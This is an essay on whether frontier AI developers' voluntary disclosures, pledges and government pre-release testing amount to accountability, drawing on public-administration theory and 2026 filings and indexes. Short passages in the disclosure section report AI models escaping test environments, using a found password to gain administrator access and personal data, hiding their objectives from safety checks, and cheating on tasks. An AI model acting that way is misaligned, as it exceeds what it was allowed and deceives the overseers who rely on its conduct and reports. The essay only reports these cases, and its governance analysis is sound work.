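# Whether voluntary engagement by frontier AI developers with governments amounts to accountability

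## What voluntary engagement consists of

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The usual list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Journalists also call them "frontier labs" (Fortune, 2026). Since 2023 these companies have dealt with governments over the dangers of their products, and for most of that time no law required them to. They publish reports on what their models can do, sign pledges, give government testers access to models before release, pay for safety research and brief policymakers. Voluntary engagement means anything a company does towards a government or the public about AI risk without being legally required to.

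What counts as voluntary under that definition has changed over time, because some practices that companies began by choice are now legally required in some places. California's SB 53, for example, has required large developers to publish their safety rules since January 2026. A company that publishes those rules today may be both keeping an earlier promise and complying with the law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from a Washington think tank, helps explain this overlap. It found that state bills tended to pass when they mirrored what the industry already did, and that more demanding bills failed.

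### Why governments depend on the companies

The British government acknowledged its own ignorance in November 2023, when it set up a public body to test advanced models. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, said that only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems. Most of that work took place inside the leading companies, with no common standard of quality, and nobody outside could verify the results.

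Much of this engagement depends on access to things the developer holds: the model, its unreleased versions, its training records and its usage logs. Outsiders can test a released model as any customer can, but by then the public has it too, and its safeguards are switched on. If the model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, that shows the safeguard worked that time but gives little evidence of whether the model could have answered correctly. To measure that capability, testers need a version with the refusals reduced or removed, and if nobody can download the model, only the developer can supply one. Developers frequently do so for the US government's testers, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency within the US Department of Commerce.

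Companies also need governments' help to test their models. Tests that bear on national security require very sensitive knowledge, and the British officials argued that only governments can run them. A company may struggle to judge how close its model comes to a working weapon design unless someone with access to classified information reviews the model's answers. The American testing agreements therefore allow for work in classified settings.

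In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human direction. Until then, the Trump administration had worked to remove AI regulation. CSIS recounts that the White House then briefly explored government review of the most capable models before release, and that Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser, spoke of releasing models only "after they've been proven safe". The order President Trump signed in June was milder, creating a framework under which companies can choose to give the government early access.

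### Five kinds of engagement

Companies disclose risks by publishing what they have found about a model's dangerous abilities, how well its safeguards hold and, sometimes, what has gone wrong. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a series of such admissions in 2026, when Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each reported that models under test had reached beyond their test environments.

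Developers also make commitments, which are public promises, often to a government, that carry no legal penalty of their own if the company breaks them. The best-known sets are the promises seven companies made to the White House in July 2023, those made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

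Giving outsiders access to models is a separate practice, though companies often promise it in the same documents. The outsiders may be government scientists, private evaluators or hired auditors. The agreement determines what they can see, for how long, and whether they may publish their findings.

Funding safety research means paying people outside the company, mostly in universities and nonprofit groups, to study how AI systems fail and how to prevent it. Some cooperation happens through joint bodies. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* describes how Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum five days after the 2023 promises. The forum is an industry group whose aims include independent, standardised evaluations.

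Companies brief policymakers both in public testimony and in private conversation. Microsoft, Meta and Google have all given evidence to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights for its work on AI. The day that produced the voluntary safety accord began with a closed-door lunch between technology executives and President Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A briefing becomes partly lobbying when the company uses the same meeting to explain the technology and argue for its preferred rules.

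### The basic documents

A safety framework is a company's published statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It applies to the company's models in general. A typical framework lists a few severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. It describes how the company will look for signs that a model could contribute to these harms and which protections must be in place if the signs appear, such as stricter filters on what users can ask or tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output). Lawmakers often call such a framework a "safety and security protocol". CSIS notes that companies may redact or summarise the published version to protect commercial information.

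A company publishes a system card when it releases a model. The card describes what the model can do, which tests the company and any outsiders ran, the results, and which safeguards the company added. It shows how that model fared under the rules in the company's framework, and the company writes both documents.

The tests are usually called evaluations. The British founding paper sorted them into four areas: abilities that could help someone cause harm, effects on society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and tendencies that might lead to loss of control, such as a system deceiving its human operators or copying itself. One common method is red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make the system misbehave.

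In pre-deployment testing, people outside the company examine a model before its release. The company gives them access, and they run evaluations over days or weeks and report back. The company can then fix the problems they found, delay the release or go ahead. The version they test matters a good deal, because a model can change between an early test and its launch. Ee and O'Brien noted in 2023 that the promises to the White House did not specify which version should be tested or how the results should affect the decision to release.

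### The two government testing bodies

The UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading AI models before and after release. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the government renamed it in February 2025 to signal a stronger focus on security (techUK, *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda*, 2025). According to a minister's statement in UK parliamentary records, it focuses on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and leaves questions of bias and free speech to others. The institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

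The Institute's founders wrote that it "is not a regulator", that it would not certify any system as safe, and that it would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Its access depends on the companies' agreement. *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported calls at a parliamentary event on 7 September 2026 to change this by putting the Institute on a statutory footing.

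Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST and also began as an AI Safety Institute. In 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its new name and purpose and made it the industry's main federal contact for testing and joint research (NIST, 2025). By late November 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though CAISI is still the name used in most documents about its work.

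Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to American testing in August 2024, as MeriTalk reported, and later renegotiated their agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public had never seen. NIST's description of CAISI, in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also gives it the task of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The UK Institute's founding paper contains no such task.

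The June 2026 order added another route for early government access. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advised companies to consider whether their release schedules should allow up to 30 days for this access. In early August, a White House meeting between officials and the large developers produced a voluntary framework for these pre-release reviews. The government kept the text private, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. A month later, a group of AI policy advocates asked the president to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

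### Voluntary steps and binding rules since 2023

President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to share safety test results with the government, until President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) describes the newest voluntary step, a set of deadlines for the accord, which the White House published on 3 December 2026.

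| Date | Step | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies make safety commitments to the White House | Voluntary | Ee and O’Brien |
| October 2023 | President Biden orders developers to share safety test results | Binding, until January 2025 | CGTN |
| May 2024 | Leading developers sign the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Voluntary | CSIS |
| June 2024 | The European Union enacts its AI Act | Binding | CSIS |
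| August 2024 | Anthropic and OpenAI agree to US government testing | Voluntary | MeriTalk |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | Binding | CSIS |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act on powerful AI models | Binding | CSIS |
| June 2026 | President Trump's order invites developers to give early access | Voluntary | CSIS |
| Mid-2026 | Illinois approves SB 315, its frontier AI law | Binding | CSIS |
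| September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary | Mascellino |
| December 2026 | The six agree to hire outside auditors by 31 December | Voluntary | Stan |

### The question

Nobody disputes that the companies do these things, but people disagree about what to call the result. When technology companies signed a pledge in March 2026 about the electricity costs of their data centres, a speaker said they were "making themselves accountable to you, Mr. President, and to the American people" (White House, *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down*, 2026). That pledge did not concern AI risk, but it rests on the same idea, that a signature creates accountability. President Trump called the September accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu,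 2026) summarised the terms less enthusiastically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

A company that voluntarily discloses information, makes promises and gives testers access to its models has explained itself to others. Whether this makes the company accountable to anyone is disputed.

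## What accountability means and how to tell whether it is present

Part of the disagreement is about the word "accountability", which comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required landholders to give a count of what they owned, and royal agents recorded the results in the Domesday Books. The relationship has since reversed, and citizens now expect an account from the people who govern them. The word has also become a term of praise, which makes it hard to use as a measure. A useful definition has to be narrow enough that a well-meaning company could fail to meet it.

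### Three definitions

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, looked for a way to tell whether the European Union had the accountability deficits its critics alleged. He treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and reach a verdict, and the actor may be better or worse off as a result.

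The actor can be a person or an organisation. Outsiders struggle to find out who contributed what in a large organisation, which is known as the problem of many hands. One way round this is to treat the organisation itself as the actor. The forum can also be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or an institution, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. It must be specific, because nobody has the job of examining an explanation that isn't addressed to anyone in particular. Publicity material does not count as an account.

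The obligation to explain can come from law, but Bovens also allows for informal obligations, as with press conferences, and self-imposed ones, as with voluntary audits. The actor must at least feel obliged, "instead of being at liberty to provide any account whatsoever". The actor explains its past conduct, so accountability concerns the past, although people who expect to answer for a decision may well make a different one.

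The forum must be able to challenge both the information and the conduct, and then approve or condemn the conduct. Bovens writes of "consequences" where others write of sanctions, partly because many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress for people who complain to them. Consequences range from fines to bad publicity that ends a career, as happened to Edith Cresson, a European commissioner accused of nepotism. A body other than the forum may bring them about. For example, an audit office may expose waste, and parliament may then put pressure on the minister. Scholars disagree over whether accountability requires consequences. Bovens thinks it does, and that the possibility of a sanction is enough to distinguish accountability from the "non-committal provision of information".

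Andreas Schedler divided accountability into answerability and enforcement in a chapter of *The Self-Restraining State* (1999), a book about controlling power in new democracies. Answerability is the duty of officials to inform others about their actions and explain them. Enforcement is the capacity of overseeing bodies to punish power-holders who violate their public duties. The division suits the AI case because most voluntary engagement consists of informing and explaining, and a company can do a great deal of both while nobody has any power of enforcement over it.

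The American political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane put more emphasis than either definition on the standards against which the forum judges conduct. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane 2005) defines accountability as the right of some actors to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether they have met them, and to impose sanctions if they have not. Information and sanctions are necessary but not sufficient, because the parties must also generally accept that the standards are legitimate and that the forum is entitled to apply them. Coercion alone is therefore not accountability, so a president who cancels a company's contracts because he dislikes its chief executive has constrained the company but has not held it to account.

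Grant and Keohane also describe two traditional models of who is entitled to hold the powerful to account: those who gave them their power (delegation) or those their decisions affect (participation). The delegation model fits companies badly because nobody authorised them to act in world politics. Shareholders did entrust managers with power, but they share a narrow interest in profit, and Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect them to object when the firm gains at the expense of outsiders. A frontier developer that answers fully to its investors may therefore still owe an account to the people its models put at risk.

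### The six conditions

Taken together, the three definitions yield six conditions for saying that a company is accountable.

| Condition | Question to ask | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A forum | Is there a specific body to which the company owes its account? | Bovens |
| A duty to report | Must the company explain its conduct even when it would rather not? | Bovens; Schedler (answerability) |
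| A standard | Is there a measure of good conduct that the company cannot change alone? | Grant and Keohane |
| Power to question and verify | Can the forum ask for more and check what it hears? | Bovens (questions); Grant and Keohane (information) |
| A judgement | Does the forum reach a verdict on the conduct? | Bovens; Grant and Keohane |
| A consequence | Can the verdict lead to a penalty, a remedy or a reward? | All three; Schedler calls it enforcement |

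The list is a synthesis of these sources, and in two places it is stricter than they are. Grant and Keohane want standards that the parties accept as legitimate, which is slightly different from standards the company cannot change alone. The list uses the stronger wording because a company that can rewrite the standard at will can make it fit whatever the company has just done.

The other addition is verification. Bovens requires only that the forum can ask questions, and treats investigative powers as something that makes an arrangement better. For frontier AI, they should be one of the basic conditions, because developers hold so much of the evidence that a forum without these powers would have to take their word for the answers.

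Different bodies can meet different conditions, as with the audit office and the parliament. Government scientists might examine a model, a regulator might judge the developer's conduct and a court might impose a fine. This works as long as each body passes its findings to the next. If the scientists must keep their results from the regulator, even three capable bodies may provide little accountability.

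Bovens also treats the existence of accountability as a yes-or-no question and its quality as a matter of degree. He suggests judging quality by whether an arrangement gives voters and their representatives control, prevents abuses of power, and helps the actor learn. An arrangement can do well on one of these and badly on another. This matters for AI companies because an engineer at a developer may value outside testing for what the developer learns from it, while a member of parliament wants to know whether anyone could have stopped a bad release.

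### What accountability is not

Transparency is what people most often mistake for accountability. A developer that posts a detailed system card on its website has been transparent, even if no regulator reads it and demands to know why a test is missing. Bovens therefore regards transparency as a precondition of accountability, and Grant and Keohane likewise find that it achieves little without standards and sanctions.

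Responsibility concerns how an actor understands and carries out its own obligations. If a company's leaders postpone a model's release because its test results worry them, they have behaved responsibly, but they could have released it without answering to anybody. The distinction between responsibility and accountability is partly a product of English vocabulary. Bovens notes that French, Spanish, German and Japanese, among other languages, have no exact equivalents that separate the two.

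A company is responsive when it adjusts to what other people want. For example, it might invite comments on a draft safety framework and tighten the section on cyberattacks after security researchers complain. This consultation can improve a decision before the company makes it, but it does not oblige the company to explain a year later whether it followed the framework.

Cooperation and accountability are easy to confuse because they can involve the same two parties. When a developer gives CAISI, the American government's testing body, early access to a model and then fixes the weaknesses CAISI's scientists find, the two are cooperating on a shared problem. The relationship would also involve accountability if the scientists, or someone they reported to, could judge the company's conduct and that judgement had consequences for the company.

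Trusting someone means relying on them without checking. A minister who accepts a developer's assurance that thieves cannot reach its model weights is trusting the developer, perhaps with good reason. Accountability can give the minister better grounds for that trust, because someone has examined the security arrangements and would have objected if they were inadequate.

Legal liability, finally, is exposure to compensation claims or punishment for harm. Suppose the victim of a fraud sues a developer whose model helped the fraudster, and the developer settles on confidential terms. The payment is a consequence, but the developer may never have explained how it tested the model. In a full trial, it would have to explain itself to a court, which Bovens counts among the forums. He considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because judges apply detailed standards that already exist.

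### Virtue and mechanism

Many disputes about whether a company is accountable come from using the word in two senses. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) distinguishes accountability as a virtue, meaning that an organisation is open, fair and willing to listen, from accountability as a mechanism, meaning an arrangement in which a forum can call the organisation to account. Whether the mechanism exists does not depend on how well the organisation behaves.

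The virtue sense dominates political speech, especially in America. Bovens cites Melvin Dubnick's survey of bills proposed in the US Congress between 2001 and 2006. In each two-year term, 50 to 70 bills had "accountability" in their titles, and most of them hardly mentioned it again. The speaker who called technology companies accountable because they signed the electricity pledge was probably using the word this way, to praise their willingness to commit.

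The virtue sense is more than rhetoric, since people have seriously tried to measure it. One World Trust, a charity, built a framework that scored 30 large organisations a year, ten of them companies, on transparency, participation, evaluation and the handling of complaints. Its designers saw accountability as "less a mechanism of control and more a process for learning". A frontier developer with good documentation, regular consultations and a working complaints channel could score well on such a scale even if no outside body had power over it.

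The two senses already conflicted in a debate around 1940 between the political scientists Herman Finer and Carl Friedrich about what keeps civil servants responsible. Friedrich relied largely on civil servants' professional standards and their sense of what the public needed. Finer insisted on arrangements for correcting and punishing them, up to dismissal. Bovens thinks each view needs the other, because a forum cannot judge officials without some idea of good conduct, and such ideas have little effect if nobody can hold officials to them.

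The six conditions test whether an accountability mechanism exists. A careless company that is heading for a fine might meet all of them. A conscientious one might fail them all because no government has set up a forum, so finding that the mechanism is missing is not an accusation against the people who run the company. Without the mechanism, though, outsiders have little recourse if those people change their minds or are replaced.

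### Whether accountability can be voluntary

An obvious objection to asking whether voluntary engagement amounts to accountability is that the definition of accountability may already settle the question. If accountability requires a duty, and voluntary engagement is what a company does without one, the answer is no, whatever the evidence shows. De Boer (2023), in *Understanding the drivers of voluntary accountability by European Union agencies*, acknowledges that researchers have documented many practices they call voluntary accountability, even though the leading definitions begin with an obligation.

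De Boer's solution is to replace the obligation with an engaged forum. On this view, voluntary accountability exists when an actor commits itself to explaining its conduct, somebody scrutinises the explanation, and consequences are plausible. The main example is the December 2020 press briefing at which the European Medicines Agency announced its approval of the first Covid-19 vaccine in the European Union. Journalists asked why the agency had taken longer than its American and British counterparts and whether politicians had pressured it. Officials answered in detail, and news agencies around the world reported their answers. No rule required the agency to hold the briefing, and it publicly put its reputation at risk by doing so. A website that few people visit and nobody uses to question the agency does not qualify as voluntary accountability.

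This fairly describes what happened at the briefing, but it does not carry over easily to AI companies. The medicines agency is a public body, and its briefings added to accountability that the law already imposed. Koop (2014), in *Theorizing and Explaining Voluntary Accountability*, also studies public organisations with statutory obligations to give account, and asks why they choose to take on further, burdensome ones. If such an organisation abandons a voluntary practice, its statutory duties remain. For most of the period since 2023, a frontier developer that stopped reporting on the dangers of its models would have had few or no legal duties to give account.

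Koop argues that organisations volunteer mainly because they think giving an account is appropriate and because they perceive a threat of legislation. The second reason makes voluntary and compulsory accountability harder to separate, because an organisation that volunteers to head off a law is responding to the possibility of that law. It also suggests that the commitment will weaken if the threat recedes. Organisations can abandon voluntary commitments as well as adopt them, which in Koop's account makes them less coercive than legal requirements.

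De Boer found some evidence that organisations use this freedom. European Union agencies provided less information on social media when they could expect a more negative effect on their reputation. Social media posts are a minor form of account-giving, and the study covered public agencies, not AI companies. The pattern is still worrying, because a forum most needs information when the news is bad.

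The objection loses much of its force once one asks what kind of duty accountability requires. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* allows the obligation to be "formal, moral or practical", and Bovens, as noted, accepts informal and self-imposed ones. For AI companies, four kinds are worth keeping apart:

- A legal duty comes from a statute or from an order made under one. The company cannot release itself, and a public authority can enforce it.
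- A contractual duty comes from an agreement, such as one that gives a government laboratory access to a model. How firmly it binds depends on the terms. If either side may leave at any time without penalty, the company has promised very little.
- A moral duty may come from a promise or from the risks a company creates for others. It can be entirely real, but the company is usually the one that decides what it requires in a particular case.
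- A reputational duty exists where customers, employees, investors or officials expect an account and would make the company pay for withholding it. It lasts only as long as those people are watching and care enough to act, and whether they do is a question of fact.

These differences support two readings of the second condition. On the strict reading, only a legal duty counts. This is close to the traditional view in public administration, which, as de Boer describes it, treats accountability as a legal obligation to those whom public authority affects. The strict reading is attractive because anyone can check whether a statute exists. On the loose reading, any duty counts if the company cannot drop it at will, meaning that stopping would require someone else's consent or bring a loss that someone else controls. A fixed-term testing contract could qualify, and so could a public promise if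 breaking it would predictably bring a serious loss.

The loose reading is still stricter than Bovens's own position, since it excludes a self-imposed duty that the company can lift whenever it likes. That departure seems reasonable because it gives the word "duty" some content. It also means that evidence can help settle what would otherwise be an argument over definitions. On the strict reading, purely voluntary engagement can never be accountability, although it may help to establish it later. On the loose reading, it sometimes can be, depending on what would happen to the particular company if it stopped engaging.

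### Four imaginary companies

Real companies meet some of the conditions only partly and others in only one country, so it is easier to see what each condition contributes in simpler, invented cases.

| Condition | Publishes everything, answers no questions | Answers every question, may stop tomorrow | Must by law follow rules it wrote itself | Strict law that nobody enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
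| A forum | No | Yes | Yes | On paper |
| A duty to report | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A standard | No | Not necessarily | No | Yes |
| Power to question and verify | No | While access lasts | Yes | On paper |
| A judgement | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A consequence | Uncertain | Weak | Yes | On paper |

A developer could put every test result, incident log and internal safety memo online and never reply to a letter. Outsiders would know more about it than about any real AI company, but they could not make it explain why it released a model that had failed a test, or find out whether the logs were complete. De Boer would class this as proactive transparency, which falls short of accountability. The documents would still make it easier for others to establish accountability. A parliament or regulator with powers of its own could use them, and a journalist might find enough in them to embarrass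 the company.

A developer that answers everything is a harder case. Suppose a company's executives attend whenever a parliamentary committee invites them, hand over the documents it requests and let its experts test their models, all without being compelled. The committee then publishes its conclusions. This would count as voluntary accountability under de Boer's definition, provided the conclusions could do the company some harm. But it would not meet the duty on either reading, because the executives are free to decline the next invitation.

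That freedom affects the relationship even while the company keeps coming. Committee members who value the access have a reason to soften a harsh report, even if nobody threatens them. Something similar can happen where overseers depend on friendly relations. Bovens recounts Thomas Schillemans's research on oversight boards for independent public agencies. The agencies' directors took the boards' advice seriously and regarded them as sparring partners. The boards were good at helping the agencies learn but provided few checks on them, because they often came to share the agency's point of view. If the imaginary company had signed an agreement to keep answering for three years, and would lose a government contract by leaving early, it would have a duty on the loose reading.

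A regulator can have real powers while the company writes the rules. The law requires the company to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the regulator can inspect its records and impose fines. But the company decides what the framework contains and can change it alone. The regulator can punish a developer that skips a promised test for help with biological weapons, but not one that never promised the test. Ambitious rules also carry more legal risk than vague ones, which gives developers a reason to be vague. The company is therefore accountable for following its framework, but not for how much safety the framework provides. Some frontier AI laws now in force partly follow this design. The legislature could supply the missing standard by setting minimum contents for the framework or by requiring the regulator to approve any weakening of it.

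The last company operates under a demanding statute with independent standards, inspection powers and heavy fines, but the regulator has no budget and has never opened a file. This arrangement satisfies even the strict reading of the duty, so a legal duty is not enough by itself. The regulator makes no judgement, and the consequence exists only in the text of the law. Bovens's point that the possibility of a sanction suffices needs some care here, because a law can go unused either when nobody enforces it or when every company obeys it. An observer can tell which is the case by checking whether the regulator employs people who understand the models, sends questions, and follows up when the answers are poor. De Boer reasons that actors adjust their behaviour when experience has taught them to expect scrutiny, and a company that has filed reports for five years without receiving a query has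 learned not to expect it.

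## What companies disclose about the risks of their models

The imaginary company that publishes a great deal and answers no questions is the closest of the four to real developers. But real developers publish selectively, and what they emphasise depends on the audience.

### Cards, interviews and testimony

System cards contain most of the technical detail. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of model documentation, compared recent releases from five developers and found large differences in scope and depth. OpenAI published the most extensive safety tests with GPT-5, including attacks on the model by several outside organisations. Anthropic gave the most detailed account of how Claude 4.5 behaves as a system, and reported whether it cheated on tasks to earn a better score. Google covered Gemini 3's training data, sustainability and safety, and Meta emphasised Llama 4's environmental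 footprint. Each company decides what to include, so a reader cannot easily compare two models or notice that a topic is missing.

Executives and staff speak more freely about risk than they do in the documents they publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). In September 2026 one of the company's researchers put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

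Interviewers can also get information that a company has not published. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 Bloomberg journalists asked Amodei whether the US military had used Claude in an attack on an Iranian school that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used it. No system card would have contained that answer, because system cards describe the model rather than how a particular customer uses it.

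Testimony has a similar advantage, and a public body asks the questions. When Microsoft, Meta and Google gave evidence to the UK Parliament's human rights committee, the committee chose the subject and could ask for more information.

### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. The prospectus must describe the main risks to investors. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft, and the public version appeared on 26 October. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 93 of its 335 pages cover risk, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the prospectus of SpaceX, the rocket and AI company. Anthropic's risk section is 69,800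 words long, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The risk section in Meta's prospectus was 15,600 words long.

The passage that made headlines concerns advanced AI systems in general. Without enough safeguards and oversight, Anthropic wrote, they "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Other passages are more specific about how the company could lose control of its own models:

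- Claude writes a growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could undermine that work or introduce flaws into later models.
- Models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives. Anthropic's ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result", as Nolan quotes it.
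- The company may notice a sharp acceleration in its own development only after it has happened, a passage that Carpenter (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic's IPO statement*.
- The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to obtain administrator rights, then changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

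Mills called the filing unusually candid, but Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry, concluded in a close reading, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that Anthropic was downplaying the danger "quite a lot", since it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Both judgements are partly right. The filing is more informative about how things might go wrong than Amodei's interviews are, and a policymaker would learn more from its sentence about measuring alignment than from another estimate of doom. But Amodei's percentage estimates how likely disaster is, whereas the filing's headline sentence is conditional on poor safeguards, and an investor could read it as a warning about careless competitors.

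In September, a month before the filing, Anthropic told the press about its "strongest safeguards", and City AM used the phrase in its headline, *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. This is consistent with the prospectus, because a company can have strong safeguards and still expect to become worse at checking whether they work. But someone who read only the newspaper would not have learned that Anthropic expected this.

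An unsigned article on the website The State of AI argues that talk of existential risk used to do Anthropic little harm and helped its brand as the cautious developer, whereas risk factors in a prospectus are statements made under legal liability. This is a good reason to take the filing seriously. However, companies mainly face liability for leaving risks out, so their lawyers have every reason to list each conceivable danger and little reason to say which ones worry management most.

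The law behind the prospectus also protects investors in particular. Anthropic repeatedly presented harms to the world as harms to itself, warning for instance that AI might progress beyond the company's ability to evaluate new models and that this could hurt its business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that the company had written little about risks to everyone else and called for a second prospectus addressed to the public.

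### What OpenAI said in autumn 2026

OpenAI has published no prospectus. In late September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would postpone its own share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that it could not yet do so. Basu reported that the company was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. At its developer conference on 29 September, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, presenting more autonomous AI to developers as ready to use.

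During Altman's speech at that conference, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. The public learned of those warnings from the newspaper rather than from OpenAI. Whatever its motive for postponing the share offering, OpenAI also put off publishing a prospectus, the one document in which American law would have required it to describe its risks to the public at length. Companies that raise money privately do not have to publish one.

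### Scoring companies on what they publish

Two groups score companies repeatedly, so readers can follow disclosure over time. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they had disclosed 100 pieces of information about how they built their main model, what it can do and how people use it. Seven companies wrote reports for the researchers, who compiled the other six with some help from an AI agent. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Most of the large developers fell in the middle, and a group of seven that included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta averaged 36.

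Companies tended to publish the results of safety tests, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which matters because a model that has seen the questions may get a misleading score. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for disclosing basic facts such as the size and architecture of their models, according to the website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

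The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Changes in method explain part of this movement. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies for reports, and many companies used them to disclose information they had never published before. In 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators and made several harder to meet, so scores would probably have dropped even if no company had changed its behaviour.

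Some of the decline is real. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it had used for training, but it stopped doing so in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, though the researchers had approached new companies by then. All nine companies scored in both years wrote a report in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not write one in 2025.

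The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on their safety practices. For its July 2026 grades, staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, using public documents and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, including information sharing. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

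| Company | Overall grade, winter 2025 (Future of Life Institute) | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Information sharing, summer 2026 | Transparency score, 2025 (Wan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | Down 5 points on 2024 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B- | Down 14 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | Down 6 (Google) |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | Down 29 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D | Not scored |
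| Alibaba | D- | D- | D | 26, first time scored |
| xAI | D | F | D | 14, first time scored |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D- | 32, first time scored |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | D- | Down 37 |

Thirty-five of the 37 indicators came from the previous edition and the panel barely changed, so the two editions are fairly comparable. OpenAI's drop may still be tiny, since its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The leaders have improved since the first edition in 2024. *Future of Life Institute AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, an online post quoting IEEE Spectrum magazine, reports that Anthropic came top in that edition with a C and the other five companies received D+ or lower.

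The two indexes disagree about some companies because they count different things. OpenAI comes second in the institute's ranking, but in Wan and colleagues' 2025 transparency index it was second to last among the six companies scored every year. The transparency index gives a lot of weight to training data, energy and computing, so a company could score well on it while publishing little about catastrophic risk. Its 2025 scores also cover models such as o3 and Claude 4 (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025), which their makers have since replaced. The institute's grade for information sharing depends partly on whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. A company could reasonably decline to endorse that call and still be open about its risks.

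Neither index can establish whether the published information is true. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that merely describes its practices poorly.

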